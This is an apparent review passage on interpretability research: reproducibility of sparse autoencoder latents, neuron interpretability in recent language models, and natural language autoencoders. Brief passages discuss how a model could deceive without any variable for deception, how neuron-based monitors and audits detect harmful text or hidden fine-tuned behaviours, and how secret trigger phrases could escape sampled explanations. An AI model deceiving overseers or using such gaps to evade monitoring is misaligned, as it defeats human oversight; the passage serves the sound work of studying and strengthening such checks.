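Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 30,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose latents A and B in one SAE have these cosine similarities with latents X and Y in another:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.10 |

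Pairing A with X, its closest match, leaves B with Y, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.65.

They ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. Matching each latent to its nearest neighbour instead gave almost the same proportion of shared latents.

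On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, shared 42% of them. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levels off above zero.

SAEs overlapped less when they had more latents in total or more active at once, and overlapped more after longer training. ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did, which have no penalty and keep only the k strongest latents on each token. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were the same across seeds in GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the differences, because when fewer latents are active, absorption gets worse but overlap increases.

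Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose scored automatic labels for the latents in two Pythia SAEs, using the detection and fuzzing tests from the first section. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Latents that appeared under more seeds tended to score higher, but one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.87 even though it had no counterpart. The latent paired with it had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose selected this pair for its contrast, but it shows that a single training run can miss an understandable latent.

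### What stays the same

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few latents were close to that average. About 52% were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in no more than 5%. These figures are better than those for Llama partly because the model and the SAEs were smaller, and because a match required only similar decoder directions.

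The type of SAE made a large difference here too. (JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.)

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed the activations less well. Their latents could also be stable without being correct, because a sparsity penalty encourages exceptions such as the one for "short", and SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same exception.

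Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones, and their labels more often described surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable latents. They also contributed less to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Removing a random set of stable latents did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, even though the larger number more than offset the unstable latents' lower activity.

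The individual unstable latents changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. Any two perpendicular directions in a plane, for example, are enough to describe every point on it, so two SAEs could find the same plane and divide it differently. Similarly, the small SAE in Engels and colleagues' experiment had no natural place to put its latents on a circle.

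Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, however, the unstable latents spread over roughly 60% of the dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Knowing that a latent lies somewhere in several hundred dimensions doesn't help much in deciding what it means. The researchers also acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other causes.

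### Whether more data helps

Longer training reduced the instability but didn't remove it. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, an October study, varied the amount of data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference's even with the smallest amount, but the latents were not. These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

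| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both similarities also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Most latents thus had a recognisable partner long before they closely resembled it. Partners can also have unrelated labels. One latent in a ReLU SAE trained on 5 million tokens was labelled as being about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in the reference SAE was labelled as being about mathematical expressions and code.

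Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions, one of which is that only one set of latents minimizes the training loss. Features that lie in a shared plane can violate that condition, and then no amount of data would determine which set an SAE learns. The experiment doesn't show how well two SAEs with different seeds would agree at 500 million tokens.

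### The fifty most important latents

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, reports that the latents whose removal most increases the model's prediction error can be the least reproducible. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents by this measure had no match under another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. This matters to someone who can study only a few latents, because they might start with the most important ones.

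The cause is a single dominant direction in the activations. Language models often produce enormous values at a few tokens, which can put more than 90% of the variance in a layer's activations along one line. A TopK SAE can reconstruct the activations along that line equally well in many ways. Suppose the line points along (1, 0) and the activation has strength 1. One latent with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct it, but so can two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 0.83, because their second components cancel.

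Removing one of those two latents leaves (0.5, −0.67), which is wrong in both coordinates. The latent looks important because removing it leaves the other unbalanced, although a single latent could replace the pair. In four models, removing only the sideways part of each top latent caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

A penalty on total strength breaks the tie in favor of the single latent, which has a total strength of 1, compared with 1.67 for the pair. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents that matched across seeds from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards also helped. It raised the share of top latents that matched to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but the share among all latents stayed between 44% and 68%.

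These results are consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more. Only about 1% of latents jointly rebuild the dominant direction, so they can fill the top of a ranking without changing the overall pattern much.

### What an SAE leaves out

Two SAEs that agreed on every latent could still both miss part of what the model represents. One measure of the gap is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE doesn't explain. For Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, Templeton and colleagues' SAEs left up to 35% unexplained. The SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* seem far better, with only 0.04% unexplained, but nearly all the variance lies along the dominant direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then:

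unexplained overall = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In Qwen, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.89% of the variance (w), and the SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. They leave 33% of the remaining 0.11% unexplained, so the total unexplained variance is about 0.04%. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Training SAEs without the dominant direction reduced this error by about a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models.

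Adding latents reduces an SAE's error only up to a point. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4. The formula implies that an SAE with 32 latents active at a time would leave about 30% of the variance unexplained if it had 16 million latents in total, and about 20% if it had an unlimited number. They didn't know whether this remainder was noise or structure that SAEs can't represent.

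*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found evidence that SAE error contains both missing directions and a less regular remainder. SAEs trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general-purpose SAEs did, and a linear formula could predict less of it. General-purpose SAEs therefore seem to miss some ordinary directions that a more specialised SAE can learn. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several measures of what SAEs miss, whose percentages are not interchangeable.

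An SAE can also explain most of the variance without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the simplest test, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all 3,200, but only 43% when some features were much more common than others.

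### Measuring the loss as training compute

A more direct test is to replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse its predictions become. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − Lₘ)

Here Lₘ is the model's normal prediction loss, Lₛ is its loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss, but even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure because replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss so much.

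They preferred to ask how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts equally badly, which gives the figure from the first section, a tenth of the compute used for GPT-4. Both figures describe the same SAE, and an invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a model's loss depends on its training compute C, measured as a fraction of what its developers used:

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 × C^(−0.15)

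The loss is 2.00 at full compute and 2.12 at a tenth of that compute. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 10, then an SAE that raises it to 2.12 has a loss recovered of 7.88/8, or 98.5%. The compute figure, a tenth, is clearer because the last small improvements in loss take a lot of compute. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a study of repeated training data, found that loss increases of 2% to 4% were equivalent to losing roughly 19% to 33% of the compute.

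The GPT-4 result is from June 2024, and newer SAEs may do better. Ghosh and colleagues report a loss recovered of about 99% for BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B, but don't convert it to compute. With only 5 million training tokens, these SAEs still recovered more than 98%, although just 1.1% of the latents closely matched the reference. A compute figure measures the combined effect of all the SAE's errors on prediction, including errors in features it did find, so a figure of 10% doesn't mean that the SAE has found 10% of the features.

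### Readable latents from untrained models

If SAEs find what a model has learned, they should do much worse on a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues compared SAEs for trained Pythia models with SAEs for versions of the same models with random parameters. They used fuzzing to score automatic labels for 100 latents from each SAE.

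In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. Scores then fell almost to chance.

A possible explanation, suggested by the control, is that a network with random parameters still maps "coffee" to the same vector every time, and its layers transform that vector consistently. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active on "coffee", and a label that mentions coffee will be accurate, even though the network has learned nothing about coffee.

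Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Most latents in the random models responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Because of this difference, Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models.

A good label score is evidence that the latent follows a pattern in the text, but very weak evidence that the model learned that pattern or uses it. Comparing seeds is one way to check further. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, few latents were stable across seeds, although their labels could still score highly. Ablation tests whether the model uses a latent, which neither a label score nor a match across seeds can establish.

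### Whether a complete list has to exist

Even if a better method found the same latents under every seed and left very little unexplained, those latents probably wouldn't be a complete list of what a model represents, for three reasons.

Smith's example of coloured shapes shows why a longer list can be a worse description. The model has six variables, but the sparsity penalty favours nine latents, because each coloured shape then needs one active latent instead of two. With ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, the model would need 30 directions, while the SAE could learn 1,000 latents. The SAE would also have no latent for a combination missing from its training data, even if the model could represent it.

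In this example a complete list exists, but adding latents makes the autoencoder's list less like it. Someone could still use the nine latents to tell whether the model was representing something red, by checking only the three red ones.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives an example in which no single list of features is right. A hypothetical model has directions for 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space, which also contains 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some parts of the model use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others use the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. Both kinds of direction are features because the model uses both.

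An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up its latents. The activation for an elephant equals the elephant direction, and it also equals a sum of attribute directions. Including both at full strength would give twice the activation. Halving them would fix the total, but then no latent would have the value that the model uses. Parts of the model that use size are hard to describe with a list of animals alone, because each part would depend on a thousand animals, and parts that look up facts about one animal are hard to describe with a list of attributes alone.

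One could object that the model then has no separate idea of an elephant, only a bundle of attributes. Bushnaq answers that the elephant direction is still special because parts of the model respond specifically to it. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that this could happen but not how often it does. A list of animals would still help explain how the model recalls facts about elephants, as long as nobody took it for a list of everything the model uses.

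The third argument is that a model can know things without having any variable for them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation, meaning that a system behaves as though it knows something, but no part of it stands for that knowledge. Smith gives the example of AlphaZero choosing a move after a long search. The network may represent how good each position is, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. Some tacit knowledge seems unavoidable, because a player who had to look up a rule to know how a knight moves would still need to know how to apply the rule, and that knowledge can't always come from another rule.

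Smith doubts that language models contain a literal tree search and uses the example only to show what is possible. By the same argument, a model could deceive people through many separate habits without having a variable for deception, so a complete list of its variables would not reveal the deception.

Smith still thinks searching for features is worthwhile, because researchers can find an example of something worrying even if they can't guarantee that there are no others. If they found a latent that tracked a plan to deceive, and confirmed by ablation that the model used it, they would have good reason to act even if the SAE had missed most other features. For tacit knowledge, they may learn more by studying behaviour. People can predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic without knowing how its circuits represent numbers.

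## Neurons that group inputs by the job they do

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because single neurons looked too mixed to interpret. Some have since re-examined neurons with better tools and newer models, and found most neurons easier to describe than they expected. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, makes the boldest case in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that a network's neurons are understandable building blocks, so researchers don't have to untangle the network before studying it. He calls this a working hypothesis. In 2020, he helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of a paper on mixed neurons in image models.

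### How a neuron extends its reach

If superposition explains mixed neurons, the inputs that activate one don't have to be related. Cammarata thinks most of them are, through a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron with one narrow job takes on a related one, which can lead to another. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these inputs were unrelated.

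Leiphone's *推翻一切！* (2026), a Chinese summary of the essay, gives a longer chain. A neuron that responds to yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, then to round things, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and finally to broccoli. This example also shows the weakness of the idea, since you can connect almost any two things if you can choose the steps freely. The order in which the responses appear during training is better evidence, because the account of the "iy" neuron would be wrong if the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before "diy". Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever he has watched neurons develop, but a count of how often the steps come in the predicted order would be more convincing than examples.

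He also reinterprets the field's most famous mixed neuron, which responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Leiphone, it also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes lower its activity. The original researchers studied it partly through artificial images optimised to activate it as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, these images contained whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's job.

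Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

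Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons were still interpretable. One combined about ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered circles.

This is good evidence that a network short of neurons can merge related features instead of packing unrelated ones together, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, features shared dimensions only when each was absent most of the time. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so a layer of curve detectors is a poor place to look for superposition. Language models must handle far rarer things, such as individual people and place names.

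### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. The audit counts "poles" instead of whole neurons, because neurons in most current language models can be strongly active in two directions. Such a neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming activation x and multiplies them, after passing the first through a function called SiLU:

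a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

output = a w

The lists g, u and w are fixed after training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first sum works as a gate. If the gate's sum is 3 and the other sum is 2, the neuron's activation a is about 5.7. If the other sum is −2 instead, a is about −5.7, and the neuron pushes the model in the opposite direction. If the gate's sum is −3, a is about 0.3 in size whether the other sum is 2 or −2.

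Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Older results were far worse. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and OpenAI's GPT-2 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the improvement. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs of opposite sign counts as two clean poles.

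Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure is rough. It depends on how much weak activity counts and on what someone regards as one thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is also weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activity turned out to come just before the word "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. Cammarata considered leaving the number out, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough one.

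Even the remaining 2% to 4% of poles could matter. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, so the remainder would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each layer in an MoE model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons that were least active at each token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%.

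This tests whether the model depends mainly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. A different set of neurons is strongly active on each token, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless. It also doesn't show that a neuron has one meaning, since it could be strongly active on a few unrelated things and off the rest of the time.

Tigges and colleagues call the effect on the model modest, but it could amount to losing between a fifth and a third of the training compute, based on figures from the study of repeated training data in the previous section. Those figures come from other models, so they are only a rough guide.

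*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) directly challenges Goodfire's test, which kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left intact one more expert that handles every token. Counting that shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient, and keeping 12% was then enough to stay within the same 2.9% increase.

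The challenge also covers 23 open models, with the allowed increase in loss fixed at 2.9%. Larger models in each family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family of models | Smallest and largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 → 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 → 187,000 | 6.1 times |
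| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 → 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 → 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, fully explaining one token in the largest Gemma would involve about 286,000 neurons. Explaining one behaviour can take far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that MLP neurons gave explanations as sparse as those from SAEs.

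Part of the selectivity of expert neurons may come from the router, because a neuron that receives only a narrow range of tokens will look specialised. In two MoE models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups made by k-means, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not test Goodfire's model, in which routing depends much less on what the token is.

### How well the descriptions predict

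Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron by its computational role. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and described each one, and the researchers tested these descriptions in three ways.

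In the first test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This baseline is easy because almost no random text resembles what activates a given neuron. For a neuron about Colorado, the vaguer description "places in the American West" might score nearly as well, although it would lead the judge to wrongly predict that passages about Utah activate the neuron.

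A score of 95% can also mean many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose one passage in 100 activates the neuron, and the judge is right about 95% of active passages and 95% of inactive ones. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

Simulation is a harder test. The judge predicts how active the neuron is on each token, and the researchers put those predictions into the model in place of the neuron's real activity. The score is the share of the damage from switching off the neuron that the predictions repair:

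share recovered = (L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L꜀)

L₀ is the model's loss with the neuron switched off, Lₛ is its loss with the simulated activity, and L꜀ is its loss at the ceiling, which is the most damage that could be repaired. Tigges and colleagues report 73% for tokens on which the neuron is highly active.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000, switching off the neuron raises it to 2.010, and the ceiling is 2.002. A simulation that lowers the loss to 2.0042 recovers 73% of what can be recovered, but only 58% of the total increase. Switching off a single neuron is still a fairer baseline than the one for the "loss recovered" figures in the previous section, which removes a whole layer's activations. A cruder simulation that used the neuron's average strength whenever the description applied would show how much of the 73% comes from predicting when the neuron is active and how much from predicting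 how strongly.

In the last test, a model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description. But a description of only one of a neuron's jobs could also pass, because only one kind of text needs to activate the neuron that strongly.

These predictions are better evidence than a sensible-sounding description, since random directions and untrained networks can yield those too. In *The Dead Salmon of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to a brain-imaging study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and the standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect social emotions. Méloux and colleagues point out that even methods based on interventions can have the same problem. Tigges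 and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute.

### Two unrelated Johns

Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only a name, and in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely.

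An automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". A person who read the passages could miss the name too, since it may not have appeared in them yet. Reading the neuron's output vector, w, would also give the wrong idea of what it does. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w.

*we found an neuron in gpt 2* describes an earlier example, a neuron that promotes the word "an". Copying its activation between prompts recovered 50% of the model's performance on the task, and copying the whole layer's output recovered no more. Such a neuron could activate on texts about apples, umbrellas or hours, grouping them because the model is likely to write "an" next.

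Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a tool that picks out the concepts a model is ready to put into words (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

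The 1% figure is for a narrower question than whether neurons respond to unrelated things. In the equation for a neuron's output, the vector w is fixed, so the neuron can only add more or less of it, or reverse it. Each pole therefore has a single effect on the output, however varied its inputs. Shone and Dunlap tested whether that effect is itself a mixture, such as a push towards both "John" and "purple". Their result suggests that this is rare, but it depends on the J-lens, which is used to find concepts that the model can express. It may therefore miss a neuron whose output mainly controls some internal step.

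### Who decides what counts as one job

Whether the John neuron is mixed depends on how you group its inputs. They fall into at least two groups by subject, computer security and the Bible, but only one by the word the neuron promotes. Both groupings are valid, but the first is more useful for finding out what a text is about, and the second for explaining why the model wrote "John".

Cammarata also acknowledges that his percentages depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. He thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more. Tigges and colleagues likewise treat similarity between the texts as secondary, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

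The drawback of this flexibility is that very few neurons will count as muddled if a shared shape, a shared next word, a common history in training or a broad enough category can each make a neuron "one thing". Bricken and colleagues imagine a neuron that turns on for two of four kinds of text. If the two kinds were sedans and trucks, the neuron would represent a clean but coarse category, and if they were sedans and poems, it would be a muddle, even though the network would have done the same thing in both cases.

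Researchers can test such descriptions by using them to make predictions. If "makes 'John' more likely" is a full description, the neuron should also be active when the next word is the "John" in "John Lennon" or "John F. Kennedy". If it is active for the Gospel and the password program but not for these names, it depends on some other condition that the description leaves out. Researchers can also decide what counts as one job before they look at the neurons.

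So a neuron can be easy to describe without matching any category that people use for the texts themselves. People wouldn't normally group a password cracker with a Gospel, or "iy" with "do it yourself". But they do group things by purpose when they need to. "Things to save from a fire" might include a child, a passport and a photo album, which have little else in common. The neurons' categories are unfamiliar in a similar way, but they are not alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because each can be explained in a sentence.

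If a search for hacking neurons turned up the John neuron, a monitor built on it would also flag Bible study. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

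### Unusual texts, weak activity and combinations

Cammarata's essay was first met with enthusiasm online and scepticism from three researchers, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. All three commented before Goodfire published its November paper, which addresses Potts's objection better than Hilton's.

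testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, makes a more specific objection, that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Interpretability is meant to help people anticipate surprising behaviour, so explanations have to work on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, on tokens that make models malfunction, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

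This objection is serious because BERT's units seemed to have different meanings in different collections of sentences, and a description based on ordinary text could fail in the same way. Rare jobs are especially easy to miss. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare "tornado" mode. If a mode accounts for one in 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 500 of them has a 61% chance of missing it. A behaviour that appears only when someone uses a secret trigger phrase would be much rarer.

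Average loss can also hide the effect of weak activations. If a model's normal loss is 2, a 2.9% increase adds an average of 0.058 per token. That hardly matters if it is spread evenly. But if it all fell on one token in 100, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, so the model would typically give the right token about 1/330 of its former probability. Anyone relying on strong activations alone would need to know which tokens get worse.

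Many weak contributions can also add up. A thousand neurons that each add 0.01 along the same direction have as much effect as one neuron that adds 10, but a list of the strongest neurons would leave them out. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that, in the image classifier AlexNet, the main directions of variation across all the neurons gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons did, and people found them easier to interpret. However, AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata attributes much of the mess in older networks to their architecture.

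Shone and Dunlap found that language models spread facts over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the researchers argue that facts can be distributed and still readable. That works when each neuron contributes a recognisable part of the answer, but it would work less well for Haiku's character count, where only the sum of several attention heads' outputs has the useful shape.

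Goodfire does not expect neurons to explain everything. Its essay *the world inside neural networks* calls the evidence for curved features undeniable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says MLPs are already fairly tractable, but he expects researchers to need other tools for attention heads, which are not neurons, and for the activations that pass between layers. Cammarata also accepts that nobody yet knows how much depends on combinations of neurons.

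## Translating activations into English

Neurons and latents both divide an activation into parts that somebody then has to label. Anthropic researchers have developed the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which instead turns a whole activation into a few short paragraphs of English. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by compressing activations and rebuilding them, but the compressed form is text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested the method on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

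### A round trip through text

An NLA involves three copies of one language model. The first is the target, which stays frozen and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description. The third, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training lowers the loss L:

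L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

share explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, z is the verbalizer's description of it, R(z) is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would explain 0% of the variance, and a perfect reconstruction would explain 100%.

At first, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation in place of an embedding. The researchers therefore cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the four or five things a language model would most need to track at each point to predict the next words. They trained the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this first stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

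The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a higher reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions get higher rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its original style.

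Neither stage checks whether a description is true. Suppose an activation comes from a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty that doesn't name any king, and that guessing the average activation would give an error of 0.80. With invented numbers, three descriptions might do as follows:

| Description | Error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| A historical text | 0.40 | 50% |
| A text about the Joseon dynasty | 0.28 | 65% |
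| A text about the Joseon dynasty that mentions King Sejong | 0.26 | 67.5% |

The last description is false, but it earns the highest reward if the reconstructor has learned to associate Sejong's name with texts like this one.

The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Opus 4.6's NLA explained the least of the three but did best on four of five tests of what the descriptions contained, so a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more informative description. As with SAEs, a better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the method captures any particular feature. In an outside test, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA trained on a Qwen model's activations explained 70% of the variance, using only 20,000 documents.

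### What the descriptions revealed

The five tests used activations that should contain some known fact, such as a user's occupation when the conversation reveals it. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6's NLA went from 83% to 86% on one test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model given the original text would probably do well on all five. The tests therefore show that training makes the descriptions more informative, but not that NLAs find things a reader of the text would miss.

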